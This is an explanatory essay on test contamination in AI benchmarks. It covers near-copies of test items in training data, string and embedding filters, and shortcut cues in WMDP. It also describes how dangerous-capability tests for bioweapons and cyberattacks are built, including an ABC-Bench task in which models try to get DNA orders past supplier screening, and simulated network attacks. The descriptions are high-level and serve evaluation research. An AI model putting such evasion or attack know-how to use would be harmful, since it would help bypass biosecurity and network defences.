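ARC Prize doesn't say what Astra was trained on, so its account doesn't show whether the training included similar games. In its report, the foundation warns of this possibility, which it calls "domain-specific overfitting" and which includes training on many generated lookalikes. Its official scores are supposed to discount such preparation, but the organisers can't inspect a company's training data.

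Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and has not explained the model's gain on the test, which the organisers credited to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* provides some indirect evidence by comparing the result with one from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

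Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of games. We would expect it if Opus 5 had practised many common mechanics but few unusual combinations, as with the networks that could "walk twice" but not "jump twice". But two games are very little evidence, and the tests may differ in other ways, such as how much a model has to remember. The Opus 5 result also can't be extended to Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3.

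### What a private, dissimilar set rules out

ARC Prize has written that because of the hidden games, "these games can't be memorized". This is nearly right for the games themselves, since the fully private ones have never gone to a commercial model's servers. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% in the 2026 contest. The official games in that contest are the fully private ones, so programs can do well without any leak.

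Astra's scores come from the semi-private games. A leak is possible, because OpenAI's servers received these games when the organisers tested its earlier models, but it is unlikely to explain the scores. A player must complete each level to reach the next, so models that scored under 1% would rarely have got past the first levels. Records of those tests would contain little about the later levels, which carry most of the weight in the score.

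Luck is also an implausible explanation. The designers ran random players on the games for up to a million steps and aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed some introductory levels to be easier. Because the private games differ from the 25 public ones, memorised solutions to the public games would be of little use.

The foundation's precautions make it more expensive to train a model on a very wide range of generated games, since a developer can't simply copy the public ones, but they don't prevent it. Whether a game is out-of-distribution depends on what the model trained on, and the designers could compare their private games only with the public ones. If a developer had generated a million games with every mechanic that its staff and models could think of, many private games might resemble some of those.

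Broad improvement in reasoning could explain the same scores. While the ARC-AGI-3 scores were rising, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Faisal, the organisers think such results draw on a shared set of abilities, including planning and exploration. Practice on grid games is unlikely to produce a proof in number theory, but it could still explain part of a score on grid games, so both explanations could be true.

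New private games could help to separate them if the designers varied one thing at a time. One set would use a familiar mechanic in an unusual combination, and another would use a mechanic absent from all earlier games, with both sets equally hard for people. A model that had mainly practised common mechanics should do worse on both sets than on ordinary private games, while a model with a general ability to learn games should do almost as well on them. These tests would work best on a model whose training ended before the designers thought of the games.

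A kind of problem can be new to models only once, though, so the launch scores of March 2026 are the closest ARC-AGI-3 came to holding out the format itself, although three games had been public since the previous summer. Those scores were very low, possibly in part because of the standard set-up's limited memory. Running models from that time, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, with the adapter would show how much the limited memory lowered the scores. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, when it will have another chance to test models on an unfamiliar format, using both set-ups from the first day.

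## Near-copies of test items in training data

The ARC organisers can keep their private tasks off the internet, but most other tests have public items. Even a secret item may not be new to a model, because someone else may have set the same problem independently. A developer who removes every copy of a test from the training data can still train a model on the same problems worded differently.

### Copies, near-copies and similar texts

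MBPP is a public collection of short Python programming exercises. One item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The official solution keeps a stack of lists to unpack, takes elements off the end one at a time, and then reverses the result. Spiesberger and colleagues found another program that does the same thing in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. This program works from the front of the list and calls itself on each inner list.

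An exact copy would be the MBPP item itself, unchanged except for formatting. The second program is a near-copy because it poses and solves the same problem in a different form. An exercise on reversing a list would only be similar, because a model could learn to do it and still be unable to flatten a list. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a near-copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Their definition includes problems more general than the item, so an exercise on listing the elements two lists share is a near-copy of an item on checking only whether they share any.

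The team had a language model sort 2,350 near-copies by how each related to its test item. About half were near-copies of MBPP items, and the rest were of problems from CodeForces, which hosts programming contests.

| Form of the near-copy | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same wording | 15% | 2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 10% | 19% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 8% |
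| Another human language | 2% | 1% |
| The complementary problem | 2% | 4% |
| A more general problem | 8% | 23% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63% | 43% |

The last two rows are copies only in a loose sense. In one MBPP item, the solver gets a string of 0s and 1s and must find the most by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any unbroken stretch. In its near-copy, the solver must find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The method for the second problem also solves the first if the solver counts each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. A student who saw that connection would deserve credit for it. Training on near-copies this loose is hard to distinguish from ordinary teaching.

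### Filters and what they miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared strings of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical filter, which indexes every run of eight words in the test items and deletes any training document that contains one of them. The highest contamination rate the developers found in any of their datasets was 0.026% of documents. They acknowledge that the filter cannot find paraphrased or translated items, so the low rate is little evidence that near-copies are rare.

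*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewording easily defeats string-matching filters. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The reworded version has the same ducks, numbers and answer ($18), but the two texts share no more than four words in a row, so a filter that looks for runs of eight, ten or 13 words would miss it. String matching also wrongly flags unrelated questions, such as two algebra questions that offer the same set of "true" and "false" options.

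A second kind of filter uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then sets a threshold for how similar a text can be to a test item before it is flagged as a copy. Yang and colleagues found no threshold that suited every subject. A strict one worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while a loose one raised many false alarms in algebra. They therefore used embeddings only to find the closest candidates, and had GPT-4 judge whether each was the same problem as the test item. In their trials, this method caught nearly all the reworded items, while the ten-word filter caught none.

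They also trained models on reworded test items, then tested them on the original versions. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and a related coding model's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. This shows that models can benefit from memorisation even when the test wording differs from the training wording. The experiment doesn't measure performance on items that have no near-copy in the training data.

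Some cases are hard to classify. In one GSM8K test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The solver has to add the father's and brother's present ages, which gives 50. A problem in the GSM8K training set has the same structure but different names and numbers, and its answer is 47. Yang and colleagues left open whether training on the second problem contaminates the first.

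Some developers have since adopted methods like theirs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter for post-training data that combines two measures of similarity with a model as judge. The filter removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 1,808 test questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked, so a tiny share of the data can affect many tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, a manageable total of about five million pairs. The pre-training data of a large model is too big to check so thoroughly, and it may also contain translations. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on training text in 36 languages, cites evidence that text-overlap checks can miss translated test items, which can still inflate scores.

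Even exact copies of test items still get into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four open models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then recited other items from the same test. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval with the official solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in one problem, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. When the team marked every recited item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This adjustment may be too harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. It is also incomplete, because the team counted only word-for-word matches.

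Detecting near-copies from the model alone is harder still. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on a reworded item will not complete the original text. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a detector based on a model's internal activity. The detector requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed models. It also requires a second set of questions interchangeable with the test's own, which most benchmarks lack. Even when both are available, a negative result is only weak evidence that the test is uncontaminated.

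### Practising the kind of question

A model can also improve on a test without training on any version of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the pre-training data, and they regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

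Researchers compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. At the same amount of pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which closed the gaps. The newer models had probably already trained on similar material.

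In a further experiment, the team changed the format of the questions. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) are normally scored by which answer the model finds the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage when scored this way, but they were well ahead when the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with all four options listed. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the team stopped listing the options. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had mainly become better at handling multiple-choice questions.

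Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models on test-like problems to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for AI is to give every model the same practice, as Hardt proposes. However, a high score after 600,000 practice problems would not show how well the model does on a less familiar kind of problem.

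### Searching Olmo 3's training data

In a study released in February 2026 and since revised, Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common near-copies are and how far their effect spreads. They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in five datasets.

They computed an embedding for every text and every test item. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took the 0.1% of texts in each dataset that were most similar to it, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check 100 of these for near-copies. A stronger model rechecked the pairs Gemini accepted. They needed this check because even at the highest similarities, only 60–85% of the candidates were near-copies.

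Every MBPP item had at least one near-copy, and so did 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems. The researchers call the presence of near-copies "soft contamination". They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected this error. The search found no near-copies of MuSR, a test that includes murder mysteries.

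A judge that occasionally makes mistakes can badly distort a count of this kind. If it wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated texts and sees 100 of them for an item, it will accept at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99\%,$$

even if the item has no near-copies at all. In a check against human labels, the first judge did accept around 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. But it classed about 40% of all the MBPP candidates as near-copies, far more than errors at that rate would produce, so the MBPP result is sound. It is also unsurprising, since MBPP asks for things like the volume of a sphere or the even numbers in a list.

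The CodeForces figure is less certain. The search confirmed 1,150 pairs, about 2.5 per problem from up to 500 candidates. Wrongly accepting one candidate in 200 would produce as many, and the human check was too small to rule out that error rate, although the second judge should have removed some of these false matches. The first judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces near-copies that were more general than the test item, and Spiesberger and colleagues regard all their counts as lower bounds.

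They then ran the filters that developers have described on the confirmed pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces near-copies removed | MBPP near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (shared 50-character strings) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These rates probably understate what the filters would remove from raw data. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for overlap with tests, which may have removed the near-copies that are easiest to catch. The table shows that more filters of the same type would remove little of what remains.

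### Training on near-copies of half a test

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each of three tests in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or near-copies of the items in one half, with worked answers, then scored it on the original items in both halves and on a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability. If scores rise on the half not used for fine-tuning but not on the control benchmark, they call the gain shallow generalisation.

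The team made the near-copies differently for each test. MuSR builds each murder mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, such as their means, motive and opportunity. The team generated new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing facts that did not affect the answer. For MBPP they had a model write alternative solutions, and for ZebraLogic they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or changed the categories, for instance from colours to shapes.

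Let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be the model's accuracy on the half without copies before and after training, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ its accuracy on the control. The part of the gain that does not carry over is

$$D=(U_1-U_0)-(C_1-C_0).$$

The table gives the gains in percentage points. MuSR and ZebraLogic each have several kinds of near-copy. The results shown are for the most heavily altered stories in MuSR and the simple rewordings in ZebraLogic.

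| Test and control | Trained on | Copied half | Other half | Control | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 | +21.9 |
| MuSR, TrueDetective | Near-copies | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 | +20.4 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +7.1 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | Near-copies | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| MBPP, HumanEval | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 | +8.5 |
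| MBPP, HumanEval | Near-copies | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 | −4.5 |

The MuSR result fits the definition of shallow generalisation. Training on near-copies raised accuracy on the other half from 66.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the control, a set of detective stories called TrueDetective, rose by only 1.5 points. However, the small rise on TrueDetective is weak evidence that the model's detective skills did not improve. The model scored 28.3% on it before training, when guessing would give about 24%, and a test this hard for the model might show little change even if those skills had improved.

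The MBPP near-copies, by contrast, raised HumanEval scores by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on MBPP's other half, so this gain was not shallow. The solutions in the training set took varied approaches and had a comment explaining each line, so they may have been good programming lessons. Exact copies of MBPP produced the pattern expected from memorisation, with a large gain on the copied items and almost none on the rest. The difference of +8.5 in that row comes mostly from a fall on HumanEval, so a tester should report both gains as well as $D$.

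Training on near-copies of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly changed the score when the copies were only reworded. When the team also shuffled the clues and changed the categories, accuracy fell by about nine points on both halves. They tentatively suggest that these puzzles had become too unlike the test. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of the items were already in Olmo 3's training data.

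Each test has only a few hundred items, so chance also affects the scores. If the four scores in the formula are independent, the standard error of $D$ is about 6 points for the near-copies of MuSR and 7 for those of MBPP. Only the MuSR difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Copies or practice

In the MuSR experiment, test items without any copy in the training data gained as much as those with one, so the model must have learned something that all the mysteries share. It may have learned to check each suspect's means, motive and opportunity in turn. It may also have picked up the reasoning style of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the worked answers and scores 91.6% on this test. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, accuracy rose to about 82%, compared with 87% with Opus's answers.

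If so, training on new mysteries of the same type might have worked just as well, and the effect would be closer to training on the test task than to copying. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to rule out similarity alone as the cause. They fine-tuned the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data that most resembled MuSR items, and its score barely changed. But the closest of these texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the team found no MuSR-like problems among them. A better comparison would train the model on new mysteries from MuSR's generator, with worked answers by the same model. The team generated 250 new mysteries but does not report training on them.

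### Near-copies at a realistic rate

In those experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of copies. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran a version in which near-copies were mixed into ordinary data at a rate they estimated from the MBPP search. About 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were near-copies, so the rate for a given item is

$$0.4\times0.001=0.0004,$$

or four in every 10,000 training examples.

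They fine-tuned three models, each on 10,000 examples. The clean version contained no MuSR material. In the contaminated version, 500 examples were near-copies, four for each of 125 MuSR items, and a third version had exact copies in their place. After ten passes through the data, the models had these scores on the other 125 items:

| Model | Clean | Near-copies | Exact copies | Gain from near-copies |
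|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 11.4 points |

Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model got worse. It scored 57.4% after five passes, slightly more than the contaminated model at that point, and then dropped to 51.0%. The contaminated model's lead would be 5.0 points instead of 11.4 if measured against the clean model's earlier score. The Qwen results are more reliable because both clean models improved with training and the contaminated ones were already ahead after five passes.

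The word "realistic" also needs qualifying. Four in 10,000 is the rate for one item, but the team copied 125 items at once, so near-copies made up 5% of the training data. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are widespread, whereas the team had found no near-copies of MuSR items. For a test made of common exercises, 5% may not be far off. The cleaned-up version of MBPP that the team used has 257 test items, which would give about 10% at this rate, or less if some texts are near-copies of several items. For an unusual test such as MuSR, 5% is a hypothetical scenario rather than an estimate. The clean data also contained no mysteries of this type, so this run, like the earlier one, does not show how much of the effect comes from near-copies and how much from practice.

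### What this means for concept groups

Holding out half of a group of tasks may be a weak test of understanding. Suppose a team publishes ten of its 20 "inside and outside" tasks, and variants of those ten get into training data. A model can then learn the group's usual frames and actions from the variants and do well on the ten private tasks, much as practising on generated lookalikes can raise scores on private ARC tasks.

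In the MuSR experiment, the model ended up scoring 87.5% on the copied half and 87.9% on the other, so comparing the two halves would not reveal the problem. Equal scores on public and private items therefore do not show that a test is clean.

Keeping a test private is therefore a limited defence. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. Holding items out prevents them from leaking into training data, reworded or not. It does not prevent contamination from source material that was public before the item was written, or from familiar templates reused in new items. For familiar templates, they recommend testing on altered or newly generated items as well, and reporting both scores.

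It is safer to hold out a whole concept group, including all its templates. New items also help, especially if their writers have not seen the published ones and write them after the model's training has ended. Yang and colleagues suggested one-time exams, similar to weekly programming contests. A new item can still be a near-copy of an old problem, so its writers should search for earlier versions before relying on it.

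Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a control benchmark with every test. For "inside and outside" grid puzzles, the control could be written questions about which animals a fence keeps in. If a new version of a model gains 20 points on the grid puzzles and two on the fence questions, the gain probably comes from practice with grids. If both scores rise by 15 points, a better grasp of containment becomes more plausible, although general progress in reasoning would produce the same result.

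Their own experiments show how hard it is to find a good control. The model has to score well above chance on it, which ruled out TrueDetective. The control also has to test the same ability, but ARC-Challenge's science questions have little to do with logic puzzles. Finally, it has to be free of contamination, and HumanEval is among the most widely copied tests.

The control has to be large as well. If all four scores in the formula for $D$ are near 70% and come from $n$ independent items each, the standard error is

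$$\sqrt{\frac{4\times0.7\times0.3}{n}},$$

which is about 9 points for 100 items. To get it down to 3 points, each test would need more than 900 items. Using the same items before and after training reduces this number, but a single group of ten tasks is far too small. A tester would have to pool many groups and accept a verdict on the test as a whole.

### Whether models need to generalise far

Some people would reply that this matters little in practice, because a model trained on every common task seldom meets an unfamiliar one and can be useful even if all its generalisation is shallow. Near-copies in the training data help somebody who needs a nested list flattened. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their project. They answer that developers who take this route should say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate. They add that covering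 the known tasks very well may not be the same as handling new ones.

The difference between understanding and memorisation matters more when real work often departs from the familiar version of a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a trial on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The whole drop cannot be attributed to familiarity, because the changed tasks may also have been harder and the paper reports no human scores for comparison. Both models still solved most of the changed tasks, so their ability was not confined to the familiar versions.

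Open training data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect tasks that people bring to a model, count the near-copies of each in its training data, and compare the model's accuracy on tasks with many near-copies and tasks with few. They would have to match the tasks for difficulty, since in the Olmo 3 search the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-copies. If the model were much less accurate on tasks with few near-copies, its usefulness would depend on whether its developers had foreseen what people would ask.

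## How dangerous-capability tests are built and what memorisation does to them

Some test scores affect how a company may release a model. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Developers run such tests on their own models, and outside specialists also test many of these models. The specialists include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 leading systems.

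### How the scores feed into safety rules

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies should use test results in such a framework. If a measure of danger passes a threshold, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength in place, and if it can't provide them, it should pause development or release. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

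OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for computer attacks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. After early tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards.

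No single test measures a threshold like this directly, so the company has to judge what its test scores imply. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that many thresholds in the frameworks rest on unmeasurable words such as "severe".

A misleading score can lead a company to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. A harmless model may score well by exploiting a flaw in the test, and a dangerous one may score badly because it refused to answer or lacked the right tools.

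### Testing knowledge and laboratory skill

The simplest tests are organised by subject. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its biology part has 1,273 questions in six topics. The questions are harmless in themselves, but they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need.

Other tests are organised by practical skill. LAB-Bench includes tasks such as interpreting scientific figures and finding faults in laboratory procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot experiments. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares report that the best model in the original 2025 study scored 43.8% on this test, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%.

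A high score on written questions doesn't show how much a model would help in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks. Access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their chance of completing the tasks, although it brought modest gains on some intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and probably different models, so their results can't be compared precisely, but they suggest that physical skill is still an obstacle.

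### Testing the steps on a path to harm

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, organise their test by steps that someone might have to take to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence. They propose seven principles for such tests:

1. The tasks should measure abilities that could contribute to serious harm, without spreading dangerous information.
2. The model should work as an agent, with software tools and web access.
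3. The tasks should cover a wide range of abilities.
4. Together, the tasks should follow the steps of a path to harm.
5. A program should check the results where possible, so that scoring is objective and repeatable.
6. Testers should be able to run the test quickly on many models.
7. The test should include results from a clearly defined group of people.

ABC-Bench has three tasks. The model designs DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, tries to get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use, and programs a laboratory robot to join fragments. The study compared eight models with biologists who had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming. The table shows average scores for five of the models, counting partial credit and excluding refusals.

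| Solver | DNA fragments | Supplier checks | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused at least half) | Refused all | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused all | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Biologists | 33% | 22% | 20% |

The biologists' scores probably understate their skill. The biologists had to write code for work they would normally do with specialised design software, and some lost marks through programming errors. Multiplying the scores would not give the chance of completing the whole path, because the scores include partial credit and the three tasks leave out other necessary steps.

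The robot task carried over to a real laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model, wrote programs that assembled the right DNA in all three experiments. A person passed error messages back to the model until each program ran.

Liu and colleagues point out that models did worst on the supplier checks, the only task without a published method. We would expect this if the models relied on recall, but the task may also be harder. Gemini scored 16 points lower on the supplier checks than on the fragment task, and the biologists scored 11 points lower, with a standard error of about 14. Greater difficulty could therefore explain all of Gemini's drop, but it is less likely to explain Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 57 points.

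### Answering without the question

The evidence of shortcuts is clearer for WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer to 46% of the biology questions. Three models that were given the options without the questions scored 50–55%, when guessing would give 25%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cut-off of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

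All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly in this way. If they had been guessing independently, they would have agreed on the right answer to only about 20 questions ($1273/4^3$). O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 questions "robust".

That name is slightly too strong, because some cues evidently remain. Llama 3.3 got about 696 questions right from the options alone, so removing the 405 still leaves it with about 291 right out of 868, or 34%.

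A model that picks the right answer from the options alone isn't always using a shortcut. If three of the options are false statements about biology, someone who knows the subject can pick the true one without seeing the question. The longest-option rule takes no knowledge of biology, but a model's 50–55% score could come from a mix of such cues and real knowledge.

Tests that use DNA sequences instead of questions could have a similar weakness. If a model has to sort sequences into two classes, and the classes differ in how often each DNA letter occurs, the model could succeed by counting letters. Testers can check for this by measuring how well a program that only counts letters does on the same test.

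### Removing a subject from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested directly how much of a WMDP score comes from having read about the subject. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable weights, on the same amount of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

The strong filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8–9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the main body of training text, but in the final stage of training it used a second model to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

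The team tested each model in two formats. In the usual one, the model saw the question and all four options. In the other, it saw only the question, and the team checked which option it gave the highest probability. The second format prevents the model from comparing the options, but the team had to leave out 197 questions that make no sense without them.

| Training text | 405 shortcut questions | 868 "robust" questions | Options not shown (1,076 questions) |
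|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 57% | 34% | 27% |

Guessing would give 25% in every column. The filtered models scored about that when the options were hidden, so they had learned almost nothing that helped them answer. They got 34–35% of the "robust" questions right when the options were visible, about what Llama 3.3 would get without reading the questions. Cues in the options could therefore explain all of the filtered models' score above chance.

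In the first column, filtering cut the score on the shortcut questions by 16 to 24 points, more than on the "robust" questions. The answer options were the same for every model, so part of the unfiltered model's success must have come from its training data. The 49% that remained after strong filtering is closer to what a model could score from the shortcuts alone, though it may also reflect general biology that the filter let through.

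The filtered models might have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on test practice would suggest. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the "robust" questions, so the gap between them remained.

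The filtered models showed no overall loss on MMLU questions from subjects other than biology or on tests of common sense. They could also read and use facts about the missing subject when given the relevant text. The team tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the matching summary.

This matters for safety because a model with web search can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may then add little, since a person could use the same search tool directly. This argument is weaker when the person couldn't understand the papers without help.

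The filtering was fairly durable. When the team fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from papers on the removed subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. Chan and colleagues report a less encouraging case with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by fine-tuning.

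The experiment is a much stronger test of cause and effect than a comparison of unrelated models, because the team controlled what each model was trained on. But it doesn't separate memorisation from understanding. Many of the WMDP questions are about experimental findings, which nobody could work out without having read them. A knowledge test is meant to measure recall of facts like these. The score is misleading only if the model has memorised the test item, or if somebody takes the score as evidence that the model could plan a new experiment. If the training text contained copies of the test questions, the filter would have removed many of those too, so the experiment can't show how much recall of facts or recall of test items contributed.

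### Known flaws and new ones in computer security

In computer security, recall is harder to separate from skill because much of the work consists of applying known techniques. Cybench is a set of 40 problems from past hacking competitions. Each requires breaking into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards, so the web text used to train a model may include them.

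Live competitions use new problems, so a model can't have seen the solutions in its training data, although the problems may resemble old ones. In 2025, GPT-5 entered several competitions while they were running. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants.

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) note in *MiST* that written tests of security knowledge often draw on the same public records of software flaws that developers use for training. Before training their own security models, they removed the records behind items in several of the tests they planned to use. They also deleted training texts that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, though this type of filter misses most near-copies. Average scores rose by 13.1 points for their smaller model and 8.6 for the larger one. Removing the records makes direct copying less likely, but other documents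 about the same flaws may have remained in the training data.

ExploitBench tests a model's ability to use software flaws to break into systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months.

Recall could explain much of this gap, because public descriptions and working attack code often exist for older flaws. But the original test no longer separated strong models from weaker ones, so the new one may also be harder. A better comparison would use similarly difficult flaws that became public just before and just after the model's training data ends. A sudden drop in the success rate between the two groups would suggest recall. If the newer flaws in the current test became public after the training data ends, the 39% better reflects what the model can do without having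 read about a flaw.

Another way to rule out recall of a particular flaw is to ask for flaws that nobody has reported. The security company Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
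| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved at every level except the highest. The difficulty labels predict success poorly, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates were almost the same on all three lower levels. Testers therefore can't treat the failure at "elite" level as the end of a steady rise in difficulty.

### Simulated company networks

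AISI uses simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In its earlier ranges, experts planted weaknesses in a chain, so that each successful step made the next one possible. AISI notes that these networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

One of them, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company in 32 steps. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version finished it in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

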